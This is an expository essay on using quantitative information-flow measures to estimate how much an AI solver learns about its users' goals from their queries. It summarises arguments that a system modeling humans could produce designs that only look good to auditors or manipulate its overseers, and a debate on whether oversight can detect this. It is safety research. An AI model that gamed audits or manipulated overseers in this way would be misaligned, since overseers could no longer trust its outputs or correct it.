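# Measuring how much an AI solver learns about its users' goals from the problems it is given

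## Why a solver that knows nothing about people still learns about its users

Some researchers have proposed building very capable AI systems for narrow technical work, such as proving theorems or manufacturing things atom by atom, and keeping those systems ignorant of human beings. But the problems people send such a system still carry some information about their goals, because a person who wants a flood barrier sends different problems from a person who wants a bus network. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that developed around programs handling passwords and cryptographic keys, provides mathematics that can measure this information. It measures how much a system reveals about a secret, usually in bits.

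The solver is the AI system that receives the problems and returns answers. A query is one of these problems, and the query stream is all of them in the order they arrive. The secret is whatever the solver should not learn, which here is the users' goal.

### The case against human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the best-known case for such systems in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). At the time, Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit. They start from the difficulty of writing down human values, which leads much safety research to refer to values indirectly, by having the system learn a model of what people approve of or of what their behaviour suggests they want. Kumar and Garrabrant call these human models, a term they also use for systems that imitate human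 thinking for other reasons. On their account, a human model captures a procedure for evaluating preferences, which may differ from the preferences themselves. For example, a model could predict very accurately whether people will say yes to a proposal without capturing whether they prefer it.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that audits of an AI system are less reliable when the system models humans. Suppose engineers want an advanced AI system to design a new city's mass transit network. They test it in a sandbox on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time the designs look sensible and come with supporting metrics. So far, the engineers have tested the designs only against human judgement. If the system has no model of human judgement, a design that looks good to people is decent evidence of a good design. If it does have one, the design may look good partly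 because the system knows what people find convincing. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as an increase in mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another, between the system's outputs and the process that audits them. They compare the system to a student who prepares from past papers, whose score becomes a worse measure of how well they know the subject as it rises.

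The argument holds only to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one, and that premise could be false. Kumar and Garrabrant also admit that an audit is not fully independent even if the system knows nothing about people, because engineers who reject flawed designs, debug the system and try again are selecting for designs that get past them. They think this selection pressure is weaker because it acts between versions of the system, not within the system's own search for answers.

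Their other main argument is about bugs. An implementation of even a perfect theory of safe AI may contain mistakes. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system's behaviour to depend on its knowledge, and a mistake to change that dependence in unintended ways, so they would rather the knowledge had little to do with human preferences. For example, an error might make a system built for a bounded task pursue some objective without limit, and it would be better for that objective to concern puzzles than to be the opposite of human welfare. A system that understands human psychology can also work out which mistakes its overseers will make, which makes manipulation easier. And if a system has an accurate account of what people value and cares about it, outsiders gain something to threaten. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry, though less, that detailed models of people might be able to suffer or might contain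 agents with their own aims. They think human modelling only slightly raises the risk of such agents.

They do not present this as decisive. It is hard to specify a useful task in a complex domain without drawing on what people want, and it is unclear how a brilliant theorem prover that knows nothing of human values would lead to a better future. Systems that fit the description do exist on a small scale, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a Go program that learns by playing against itself. The leading general-purpose systems do not fit it, because they learned from enormous quantities of human writing.

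Kumar and Garrabrant concede in their essay that even tasks that look independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations." This is easy to see in the transit network, since its passengers are human. But they say that abstract puzzles also contain information about whoever designed them, especially when the designer has tuned them to encode a more human problem.

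### Oversight teaches a system about its overseers

Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, disagreed with Garrabrant in a February 2021 discussion. He generally thought that a safe path with very little human modelling seemed unlikely to exist, and that researchers would do better to improve human oversight of how AI systems reason. Such oversight also teaches a system about people, which is a problem for the no-human-models proposal. If a system learns only from whether its results are correct, as when a proof is checked, the feedback can be nearly independent of who gives it. But if people also judge the reasoning behind the results, their judgements reflect what humans find acceptable in reasoning, and nobody has a neat human-free standard to replace them.

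Shah began the discussion thinking that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task, not on the source of its feedback. He came to accept Garrabrant's point about feedback on reasoning, at least for tasks like physics. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up. In sales or marketing, where the task already involves a lot of information about people, he guessed it might add one percent.

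Shah and Garrabrant agreed that oversight teaches a system about its overseers, but disagreed about whether that was acceptable. Shah expected a system to pick up some knowledge of people and thought oversight would be good enough to prevent manipulation. Garrabrant doubted that it would be. He could imagine overseers learning to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he had little hope that they could tell whether a system was modeling people for legitimate reasons or in order to manipulate them. Shah granted that the technical-only route might be safer for systems somewhat smarter than humans. But he also objected that a system far beyond that level, if it had goals, might want more resources, would therefore have reason to study the outside world, and could learn about the people in it very fast.

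The disagreement is mainly about how optimistic to be about oversight, and the discussion did not settle it. But it does not undermine the 2019 concession, and Shah went further. He said that, on a broad enough reading, there is always an incentive to model humans, because a system needs some information about human preferences to do anything people like. He proposed treating human modelling as a matter of degree rather than a yes or no, which makes it worth trying to measure.

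Garrabrant did not think mutual information was the right test of whether a system models humans, though he thought the right test might resemble it. A solver can learn a few bits about a user's project from the queries it receives without having a theory of the user's mind. A leakage figure measures what the solver could find out, and connecting that with manipulation takes a further argument.

### The users as the leaking system

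*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) describes security researchers' standard model of a leak, in which a program takes a secret input and produces a public output, and an adversary tries to deduce the secret from that output. When this model is applied to an AI solver, the solver is the observer rather than the program. The users' goal is the secret, and the technical problem that they and their interface make from it is the output the solver sees.

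| | Password checker | Solver and its users |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | the stored password | the users' goal |
| Leaking system | the program | the users and the interface they write through |
| What the observer sees | acceptance or rejection | the problems |
| Observer | whoever types in guesses | the solver |

A goal is vaguer than the usual secrets in the field, which are a password, a social security number or a person's location. *Modeling secrets* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) begins with these examples.

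The term "adversary" comes from the literature, but the calculation doesn't assume the solver is hostile. It measures what a party with the solver's view could infer, whether or not that party tries. The figure matters even for a well-behaved solver because what a system can do after a bug depends partly on what it knew beforehand.

The older ideal in security was noninterference, which means that the public output does not depend on the secret at all. Smith explains why this is often impossible in practice. An election has to publish a tally that depends on the secret votes, and a password checker that rejects a wrong guess reveals that the guess is not the password. Noninterference is also unrealistic for a solver's users, who would have to send the same mix of problems whatever their goals. People who send problems because they want the answers will not naturally do that.

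Leaving the goal unmentioned does not help much either. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested the reverse case, in which the language model holds the secret and the reader observes. It gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but the themes of the larger models' stories gave it away. Avoidance left traces too: one model, told to hide the word "patience", wrote about a furious day trader who demolishes furniture. A user who avoids telltale problems may leave a similar trace. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography* also considers the reverse case, applying entropy and channel capacity to what AI systems can hide from the people who monitor them.

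Smith was writing about programs, anonymity protocols and side channels, which are clues such as a chip's running time or power consumption. *Preface to the special issue on quantitative information flow* (Andrés, Palamidessi and Smith, 2014) lists applications to RSA encryption, faults in the Linux kernel and attacks on processor caches. The founders of the field did not write these papers with AI solvers or human purposes in mind.

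No published work appears to have made the transfer since, at least in the form of g-leakage, which values a leak by what the observer could do with it. The closest work is *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024), which measures how much a representation of someone's data reveals about attributes other than the intended task. It compares how well the best possible guesser does with and without seeing the representation. However, it is concerned with protecting an attribute of the data rather than the purpose for which somebody wants the task done.

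Research on prompt privacy studies what people reveal in their queries to language models. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) analyses the trade-off between hiding a prompt from the server and getting a useful answer, and its example of a revealing prompt contains a name, an address and a medical condition. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) describes the common practice of using a privacy tool to strip sensitive information from a query before the model receives it, and argues against using one such solution in every context. A structural engineering problem with the names removed still shows that somebody wanted it solved.

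### One query and two goals

A small example shows what the solver can learn and supplies the vocabulary. Suppose the users want one of two things, a bus network or a flood barrier, and the solver receives one query, which is either a routing problem or a fluid-flow problem. The goal does not fix the query. People who plan a bus network mostly send routing problems but now and then need to know how water drains from a depot, and people who plan a flood barrier have lorries to route. Suppose the frequencies are these:

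| Goal | Routing problem | Fluid-flow problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bus network | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Flood barrier | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This table is a *channel*. Each row gives the probabilities of what the observer might see for one value of the secret, so it sums to 1. Under noninterference, the two rows would be identical.

The *prior* is the probability the solver gives to each goal before it sees a query. Let it be one half each. The *posterior* is the probability after the query, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

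P(goal | query) = P(goal) × P(query | goal) / P(query)

Users who want a bus network and send a routing problem account for 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all cases, and users who want a flood barrier and send one account for 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probability of a routing problem is therefore 0.60, and the posterior for the bus network is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The same steps for a fluid-flow problem give 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 for the bus network and 0.875 for the flood barrier, so the solver learns more about the user's goal from the rarer problem.

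The solver would be right half the time if it had to guess the user's goal without a query. Once it sees the query, it can name the likelier goal and be right with probability 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.875 = 0.80, even though nobody mentioned buses or floods.

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Before the query, the solver lacks one bit about the users' goal; with four equally likely goals, it would lack two. Smith gives the example of a program that copies the last five digits of a secret number with 32 binary digits into its output. The program leaks 5 bits and leaves 27, which fits his slogan that initial uncertainty equals the information leaked plus the uncertainty that remains. The query in the example leaks some but not all of the one bit, and the exact amount depends on how leakage is measured.

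How often the solver guesses a user's goal correctly depends on both the prior and the channel. If four users in five want a bus network, the solver can be right 80 percent of the time before it sees anything, and a query through the same channel raises that only to 86 percent. *Self-Defense* (2024), which applies the theory to website fingerprinting (guessing which site somebody visits from the pattern of their traffic), draws the same distinction for passwords. An attacker may succeed because the user chose a weak password or because the system leaked information. Leakage measures only how much the system's output improves the observer's chance of success.

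These figures are upper limits on what a solver can learn, because the calculation assumes an ideal observer who has a prior over bus networks and flood barriers, has the table, and applies Bayes' rule without error. If users divide evenly between the two goals, no solver that sees one query and nothing else about them can name the goal correctly more than 80 percent of the time on average. A solver trained only on mathematics has neither the prior nor the table, and will probably do much worse.

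Smith assumes that everybody knows the prior, which is a strong assumption for a solver. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argue that a drop in uncertainty is a poor measure of leakage when the observer may start from false assumptions, and they measure the accuracy of the observer's beliefs instead. Suppose the solver starts at 0.8 for the bus network and receives a routing problem from a user who wants a flood barrier, as three in ten such users will send. Its probability for the bus network rises to about 0.92, so it becomes more certain but less accurate.

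## Defining the users' goal as the secret and writing down what the solver sees

To calculate a leak, an analyst needs a list of possible secrets with a probability for each, and a list of everything the solver might observe. A goal has no obvious set of possible values, so the analyst has to draw one up. The chosen values and their probabilities determine how uncertain the solver is about the secret before it sees any problem, and this uncertainty, measured in bits, is the most that any query stream can leak.

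If there are n equally likely goals, a solver that identifies the users' goal learns log2(n) bits. If some goals are likelier than others, the solver learns on average the Shannon entropy, which is the average of log2(1/p) weighted by p, where p is each goal's probability. In the running example, the users are equally likely to be planning a city's transit, laying out a computer chip, planning an evacuation, or only testing the solver, so identifying their goal would give the solver two bits.

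### Whose goal, and how finely divided

With four equally likely goals, one user's goal holds two bits. If the secret is the goals of a team of five, it holds ten bits when they work on unrelated things and two when they share a project. For a thousand unrelated users, the full list of their goals holds 2,000 bits. An analyst might care only about how many users have each goal. There are about 168 million ways to divide a thousand users among four goals, so these counts hold at most 27.3 bits. A solver could learn the counts well and still learn little about any particular user.

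Averaging over a population can hide how exposed its members are. Suppose four organisations use the solver equally often, and each always has a different one of the four goals. Across all queries each goal has probability 1/4, but a solver that recognises an organisation by its notation already knows its goal. Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks (2017) discuss the same problem for passwords in *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions (extended version)*. A large collection of stolen passwords shows how common each one is, but individuals have habits, such as always using their birth year. Alvim et al. therefore represent the observer's prior as a distribution over habits, each of which is a distribution over passwords. They prove that an observer who knows the habit in use does at least as well on average as one who knows only the overall frequencies. An analyst should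 therefore use a separate prior for each organisation the solver could recognise.

The analyst also chooses how finely to divide goals. Splitting each of the four into eight equally likely variants, such as eight different cities, raises the entropy of the goal from two bits to five. Merging transit and evacuation planning into "moving people" lowers it to 1.5 bits. Asking only whether the query is a test lowers it to 0.81 bits. If users can have several of the four goals at once, there are 15 possible combinations and up to 3.9 bits of entropy.

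Dividing users' goals more finely can make a leak look smaller. If four equally likely goals are each split into eight equally likely variants that produce identical problems, the secret grows from two bits to five. A one-bit leak then falls from half of the secret to a fifth, though the solver has learned the same thing. It is better to report the leak in bits than as a share of the secret, and to separate two goals only if it would matter that the solver could tell them apart.

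### Goals that change during the stream

Over ten problems, a user's history of goals holds two bits if they keep one of the four goals throughout, and twenty bits if they pick a new goal at random for each problem. If they keep their goal nine times in ten and otherwise switch to one of the other three at random, the history holds about 7.6 bits. In all three cases, the user's goal on any one problem holds only two bits.

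*Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets*, by Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues, allows the secret to be the current value, the value at a chosen time, the whole history, or the rule that generates the values. In its experiments, changing a secret more often could increase leakage, because an observer could infer the pattern behind the changes and use it to predict later values. For example, if a city agency always follows a transit plan with an evacuation plan, the solver will learn this sooner when the agency moves quickly between projects. The rule can also depend on the system's earlier outputs, so the model covers users who choose their next goal after reading the solver's answers.

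*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) measures leaks about a short-lived secret and a lasting one. It studies AI agents that research a question by visiting many websites. An observer on the network sees which sites an agent visits, and when, but not the contents. The short-lived secret is the user's request. A language model reconstructed requests from the traffic, and in the main test the reconstructions scored above 0.73 out of 1 for matching the user's task and the kind of source they needed, but 0.52 for matching the subject. Another language model assigned these scores, so they do not convert into bits.

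The lasting secret was a set of personal traits, such as religion and political ideology. With traffic from seven sessions per user, the attack recovered up to 19 of 32 traits. But the users were synthetic, and a model wrote their requests around selected traits, so real people may reveal less.

### Preferences, or the procedure for judging answers

Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people would want on reflection from the procedure they use to judge answers. Either could be the secret, and a query stream may reveal much more about one than the other. Suppose an agency sends a routing problem, rejects the answer, and sends the problem again with a lower budget limit. The solver learns almost nothing new about why the city wants buses, but it learns that the reviewers reject expensive plans. If the reviewers are equally likely to use any combination of six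 criteria, their procedure contains six bits of information, in addition to the two for the goal.

If the worry is that the solver will produce answers that merely look good, the procedure for judging answers is the more relevant secret. It is also easier to study, because an organisation can log which answers it accepts and rejects. It can't log what people would want on reflection, which Kumar and Garrabrant say people may not fully know themselves.

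If users choose each problem based on earlier answers, their secret is a strategy, meaning the problem they would send after each possible series of answers. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) treats exchanges with many rounds this way. Suppose users send three problems in turn, each of one of three kinds, and the solver answers each with either a plan or a report that no plan exists. A strategy specifies the first problem, the second for each of two possible answers, and the third for each of four possible pairs of answers. With seven choices among three kinds, there are 2,187 possible strategies, or 11.1 bits. The solver sees only the three problems that arrive, which can form 27 sequences, so it learns at most 4.8 bits. Its answers affect which part of the strategy it sees.

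### Whose prior

The solver, the analyst and the users may each assign different probabilities to the goals. A solver trained on human writing probably has some idea of which projects are common. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of people, so it would presumably start with a flatter prior. If the first solver gives transit planning a probability of 0.7 and the other three goals 0.1 each, it has 1.36 bits left to learn, compared with two bits for a solver that considers all four equally likely. The better-informed solver can therefore have the lower leakage figure, so an assessment should report both how much each solver learned from the queries and what it knows afterwards.

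A measure based on falling uncertainty can give a negative leak when the prior is confident but mistaken. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of an attacker who is 98 percent sure that a password is A and gives B and C 1 percent each, when the password is actually C. The attacker tries A, fails, and is left with even odds between B and C. Their uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, even though the probability they give to the true password has risen from 1 percent to 50 percent, a gain of about 5.6 bits of accuracy.

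Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, trace such results to using the observer's belief both to choose the observer's action and to judge whether that action succeeds. They instead judge success against a separate baseline, the available distribution closest to the truth. For a solver, this means working out its best guess from its own prior and then scoring that guess against how often users really have each goal.

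### Goals that are vague or not yet formed

The most serious objection to this approach is that a user's goal may not be a random variable, which must take exactly one value from a definite set. People often start projects without knowing what they want, and someone who sends a routing problem out of curiosity may have none of the four goals. If there is no fact about which goal a user has, then "transit planning, probability 1/4" is not the probability of anything, and the bits calculated from it are meaningless.

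The analyst can replace "what do the users want?" with a question that somebody could later check, such as whether the sender works for a transport authority or whether the query came from the team that tests the solver. These questions have answers even if the sender has never thought about their goals.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the choices an AI agent makes on one site, while browsing the web for a user, reveal something it learned on another. Each secret is a question with a fixed list of possible answers, such as whether the user is a clinician, a developer or an educator. A fact does not count as a secret if the site where the agent makes those choices could already work it out from other information, such as cookies. The user told the agents not to disclose personal details, and every task had a neutral option that would complete it. Even so,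 the agents picked the option matching the secret in 61.1 percent of the sessions in which they had learned one. Because the list was fixed, the paper could also measure how often agents picked a given option when the secret was a different item on the list, which was 1.2 percent of the time.

But the researchers invented the records containing those secrets, and a goal usually has no such record. An analyst would need real cases where the answer eventually became known, such as finished projects. The calculation also leaves out anything the solver learns about questions not on the list. The reply does make the number meaningful, but the number covers only one question, so calling it leakage about "human goals" claims too much. Adding "undecided" as a fifth equally likely answer would raise the most the solver could learn about this question to 2.3 bits, but someone would still have to define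 when a user counts as undecided.

Users who make vague requests may also leak less about their goals. When Jeong and colleagues collected browsing traffic, they rewrote underspecified requests in more detail because vague ones left too little signal. Their results therefore apply mainly to people who can say what they are looking for.

### What the solver sees

The other list covers whatever the solver can observe. Américo, Alvim and McIver (2018), in *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow*, count anything an adversary can observe about a system's behaviour, including side channels. The equivalent for a query stream includes at least the following:

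| Observable | Example | What it might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Problem content | finding short routes through a network | transport, or wiring on a chip |
| Format | a file exported from chip-design software | the sender's profession |
| Parameter values | 212 stops, a 40-minute limit | a particular city, or an emergency |
| Order | routes first, then timetables | the stage a project has reached |
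| Timing | forty problems on the night of a storm | a response to an event |
| Repeats | the same problem with a lower budget | the reviewers rejected the first answer |
| What nobody asks | many routing problems, none about fares | an evacuation, not a bus service |

Parameter values probably carry the most information about the users' goal. If there are three kinds of problem, the kind can carry at most 1.6 bits, whereas a single six-digit number can carry almost 20. Removing names from a transit problem hides little if the coordinates of the stops remain, because they may match only one city.

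Problems the solver never receives are easy to leave out of the list of what it sees, because they produce nothing to record. Shahriar and colleagues address this by including an explicit "no action" value among the things the observing site can see. A query stream needs a similar value, along with a time period, since the absence of fare problems means little on the first morning of a project.

If two observables are independent once the goal is known, Américo and colleagues combine them by multiplying their probabilities. For example, if three quarters of transit planners' problems are routing problems and four fifths of their problems arrive on weekdays, then three fifths are routing problems that arrive on weekdays. Multiplying gives the wrong probability if the planners do their routing during the week and their scheduling at weekends. The analyst then needs a probability for every combination,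 and three kinds of problem, seven days and ten file formats already make 210 combinations. Including fewer observables reduces the work, but any observable left out is counted as leaking nothing.

The order of the problems can carry a lot of information even when the solver would have received the same problems anyway. There are k! ways to order k different problems (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). Mestel proves that if the secret fully determines what the observer sees, the largest possible leak is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the observer could see. The order of k problems can therefore carry up to log2(k!) bits:

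| Different problems | Possible orders | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10^18 | 61.1 |

The order of ten problems can reveal 21.8 bits only if the secret has at least 3.6 million possible values, each with its own order. If the secret is one of four goals, the order can reveal at most two bits about it. Three problems are enough to reveal two bits, since they have six possible orders.

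Real projects also use few of the possible orders. If ten problems belong to two tasks, and the five problems within each task must come in a fixed sequence, only 252 orders remain, which is about eight bits. If an interface collects all ten problems and sends them in alphabetical order, the order leaks nothing, but users get no answers until the last problem is ready.

### The four-goal example

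The example keeps only one observable, the kind of problem. A routing problem asks for good paths through a network, a placement problem asks where to put things, and a scheduling problem asks when to do them. Each user has exactly one of the four goals and keeps it. The prior is 1/4 for each goal, and the channel is:

| Goal | Routing | Placement | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit planning | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
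| Chip layout | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Evacuation planning | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Testing the solver | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

These numbers are invented, and the zeros are the strongest assumptions among them. They mean that a transit planner never sends a placement problem, although a real planner might want to know where to put bus stops. A single placement problem therefore rules out transit planning permanently.

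Applying Bayes' rule as in the two-goal example gives the solver's posterior after one query:

| Query | Probability of this query | Transit planning | Chip layout | Evacuation planning | Testing the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 7/16 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Placement | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Scheduling | 5/16 | 1/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The solver learns a lot from a placement problem about whether the user is designing a chip, but nothing about whether it is being tested, because the probability of a test stays at 1/4. A scheduling problem raises that probability to 2/5, and a routing problem lowers it to 1/7.

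The same channel shows how much the choice of prior matters. Suppose 70 percent of users are planning transit and 10 percent have each of the other goals. A solver that wrongly assumes the goals are equally likely will guess transit planning after a routing problem, chip layout after a placement problem, and either evacuation planning or testing after a scheduling problem. It will be right 65 percent of the time, less than the 70 percent it would get by always guessing transit planning. A solver that knows the real proportions will guess transit planning after a scheduling problem too, and will be right 77.5 percent of the time. If the analyst does not know what the solver learned in training, 77.5 percent is the safer figure.

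## Choosing between Shannon and min-entropy leakage

A leakage measure expresses as one number how much a query shifts the solver's probabilities for the four goals. The two most common are Shannon leakage, which is based on the solver's overall uncertainty, and min-entropy leakage, which is based only on its chance of guessing the right goal in one try. They can give very different values for the same channel.

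### Shannon leakage

Before the query, the solver's uncertainty is H(goal), the Shannon entropy of the prior. For each possible query, the analyst calculates the entropy of the posterior in the same way, then averages the results, giving likelier queries more weight. This average is the remaining uncertainty, H(goal | query), and Shannon leakage is the difference:

I(goal; query) = H(goal) − H(goal | query)

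Information theorists call this quantity mutual information. It is symmetric, so the query carries as much information about the goal as the goal does about the query.

In the four-goal example, the prior entropy is two bits. After a placement problem, the solver gives chip layout a probability of 3/4 and testing 1/4, so the remaining entropy is 3/4 × log2(4/3) + 1/4 × log2(4) = 0.81 bits. The same sum gives the other rows:

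| Query | Probability of this query | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 7/16 | 1.84 bits |
| Placement | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Scheduling | 5/16 | 1.52 bits |

The weighted average is 1.48 bits, so one query leaks 2 − 1.48 = 0.52 bits.

It is not obvious what 0.52 bits lets the solver do. Smith argued in 2009 that a leakage figure is useful only if it helps to bound the threat, and that Shannon leakage often does not. He compared two programs that each read a secret number whose length can be any multiple of 8 bits. Here the number has 64 bits, and all values are equally likely.

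The all-or-nothing program outputs the entire secret if the secret's last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and outputs 1 otherwise. The copying program always outputs only the secret's last nine bits.

Both programs are deterministic, so the Shannon leakage of each equals the entropy of its output. The all-or-nothing program outputs 1 with probability 7/8, which contributes 7/8 × log2(8/7) = 0.17 bits. In the remaining eighth of cases it outputs one of a vast number of 64-bit values, which together contribute 1/8 × 64 = 8 bits, for a total of 8.17 bits. The copying program leaks 9 bits, so it is slightly worse by this measure.

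But anyone who reads the all-or-nothing program's output can guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight. The copying program leaves 55 bits unknown, so a guess has about a 1 in 36 quadrillion chance of being right.

Fano's inequality converts the entropy that remains, which Shannon leakage is based on, into a lower bound on the chance of error, but this bound can be loose. If there are n possible secrets, the probability that a single guess is wrong is at least (H(secret | output) − 1) / log2(n − 1). In the four-goal example, this guarantees that the solver is wrong at least 31 percent of the time, while the true figure is 50 percent. For a program that copies five bits of a 32-bit secret, Smith calculates a guaranteed error rate of 81 percent, although an observer would almost never guess correctly. No one can sharpen the inequality much in general, because it is nearly exact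 for the all-or-nothing program.

### Guessing entropy

Some analysts instead use guessing entropy, the average number of guesses an observer needs if they try values from most to least likely and learn after each guess whether it was right. With four equally likely goals, it is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. It falls to 2 after a routing problem, 1.25 after a placement problem and 1.8 after a scheduling problem. The average is 1.75, so a query reduces the number of guesses the solver needs by 0.75 on average.

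Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that an entropy H of at least two bits guarantees an average of at least 2^H / 4 + 1 guesses. For the four goals, before any query, this bound is 2 guesses and the true average is 2.5. He also proved that low entropy does not guarantee few guesses. One case of his construction is a secret that takes one value 99 percent of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be any of 9,999 others. Its entropy is 0.21 bits, but finding it takes 51 guesses on average, because the rare values take thousands.

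Guessing entropy suits an attacker who can test one candidate key after another, and *Asymptotically Optimal Massey-Like Inequality on Guessing Entropy* (2021) calls it a key metric for evaluating side-channel attacks. But guessing entropy is a poor guide to the chance of success on the first try. For the all-or-nothing program it is about 7 × 10^18 guesses, even though the program completely reveals one secret in eight. It also assumes that somebody confirms or rejects each guess. A solver would get this feedback only if users' reactions to its answers revealed whether it had inferred their goal correctly.

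### Min-entropy leakage

Smith proposed to start from the threat itself. The vulnerability of a secret, often called Bayes vulnerability, is the probability of the likeliest value, which is the chance that an observer's best single guess is right:

V(goal) = max P(goal)

After a query, the analyst takes the largest posterior probability for each possible query and averages these, weighting each by how often the query occurs. Bayes' rule simplifies the calculation:

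V(goal | query) = Σ max [P(goal) × P(query | goal)]

The sum runs over the queries and each maximum over the goals. Min-entropy is log2(1 / V), and min-entropy leakage is the fall in min-entropy:

min-entropy leakage = log2( V(goal | query) / V(goal) )

For the four-goal example, the prior vulnerability is 1/4. The largest joint probability is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 for routing, 3/16 for placement and 1/4 × 1/2 = 2/16 for scheduling. These add up to 8/16, so the solver's chance of naming the goal rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The min-entropy leakage is therefore log2(2) = 1 bit.

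Measured by min-entropy, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits and the copying program still leaks 9, which reflects how much more dangerous the first program is. The two measures give the same result for the copying program because the values it leaves possible are equally likely, and Shannon entropy and min-entropy are equal in that case. They differ when the probabilities are uneven. Suppose half of all users want a transit plan and the other half are spread evenly over a million other goals. The Shannon entropy is about 11 bits, the same as for 2,000 equally likely goals, but a solver that always guesses transit is right half the time.

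Min-entropy leakage can also be smaller than Shannon leakage. Suppose 90 percent of users want the bus network in the example with a bus network and a flood barrier, and the channel is unchanged. A fluid-flow problem raises the probability of the flood barrier from 10 percent to 44 percent, but the bus network is still the better guess. The solver therefore guesses the bus network whichever problem it sees and is right 90 percent of the time, as it would be without the query. Min-entropy leakage is zero, while Shannon leakage is 0.12 bits. A second fluid-flow problem from the same user would make the flood barrier the better guess.

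Smith defends measuring a single guess by noting that m guesses succeed with probability at most m times V, so if a handful of guesses would give an observer a serious chance, one guess already gives a noticeable one. But he admits that a single number cannot capture every threat. A third program, which always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret, has almost exactly the same min-entropy leakage as the all-or-nothing program. The third program is worse if the observer has several guesses, since eight are certain to find the secret. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse, because the observer can tell when it has the secret and guess only then. A solver that would act on a user's goal only when it was sure of it is in the same position as this observer.

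Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of a ratio, so it can also exaggerate a trivial leak. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a chance of guessing the secret that rises from 2^−1000 to 2^−700. The leak is 300 bits, but the secret is still safe. Subtracting the chances has a different drawback. It gives 0.3 both for a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and for a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, although the first matters far more. Reporting the chance before and after the query avoids both problems.

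### The average leak and the leak from one query

Both measures average over the queries the solver might receive, which suits an analyst who must decide in advance whether to allow an interface. A monitor that can hold back the next query instead needs to know what the current one revealed. Chu, Hashimoto and Seki (2019) warn in *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* that a program can have a small average leak and still reveal the whole secret on some runs. In the four-goal example, a routing problem lowers the solver's entropy by 0.16 bits and a placement problem lowers it by 1.19 bits, so the average of 0.52 bits overstates the first leak and understates the second.

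Scoring a system by its worst output has the opposite problem of overstating leakage. Smith points out that this method rates a password checker as badly as a program that prints the password, because the checker's worst output, acceptance, identifies the password exactly.

The obvious measure for a single run is the fall in uncertainty, but this can be negative when the prior is mistaken, as in the password example from Clarkson and colleagues. Bielova's *Dynamic Leakage* (2016) shows that it can also be negative when the prior is correct. In her first example, three possible secrets have probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and the program outputs *a* for the most likely secret and *b* for the other two. An observer who sees *b* can rule out the most likely secret, but their entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit and their best chance of guessing the secret falls from 7/8 to 1/2. The Shannon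 version of the measure therefore gives −0.33 bits and the min-entropy version −0.81 bits. In her second example, an output changes the probabilities of two secrets from 1/4 and 3/4 to 3/4 and 1/4. Both versions give a leak of zero, even though the observer now thinks the other secret is more likely.

The accuracy measure of Clarkson and colleagues works well in the first example, where it gives a leak of 3 bits. But the analyst must specify which secret is true. In the second example, the measure gives a gain of 1.58 bits if the first secret is true and a loss of 1.58 bits if the second is, so it gives no single value for an observer who doesn't know which is true.

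Soares and colleagues propose a separate baseline, which removes the need to name the true secret. For a single query, the baseline is the posterior. The leak is how much better the observer's action scores against this baseline when they choose it using the posterior instead of the prior. The leak can't be negative, because no action scores better against the posterior than the one chosen using it.

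The measure works for different kinds of action. If the action is a single guess, the leak is a rise in the chance of success. If the action is to state a probability for every secret, with a penalty of log2(1/p) where p is the probability given to the true one, the leak is

Σ posterior × log2(posterior / prior)

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For Bielova's output b, the old probabilities cost 4 bits on average and the new ones cost 1, a leak of 3 bits. For the reversed opinion the formula gives 0.79 bits.

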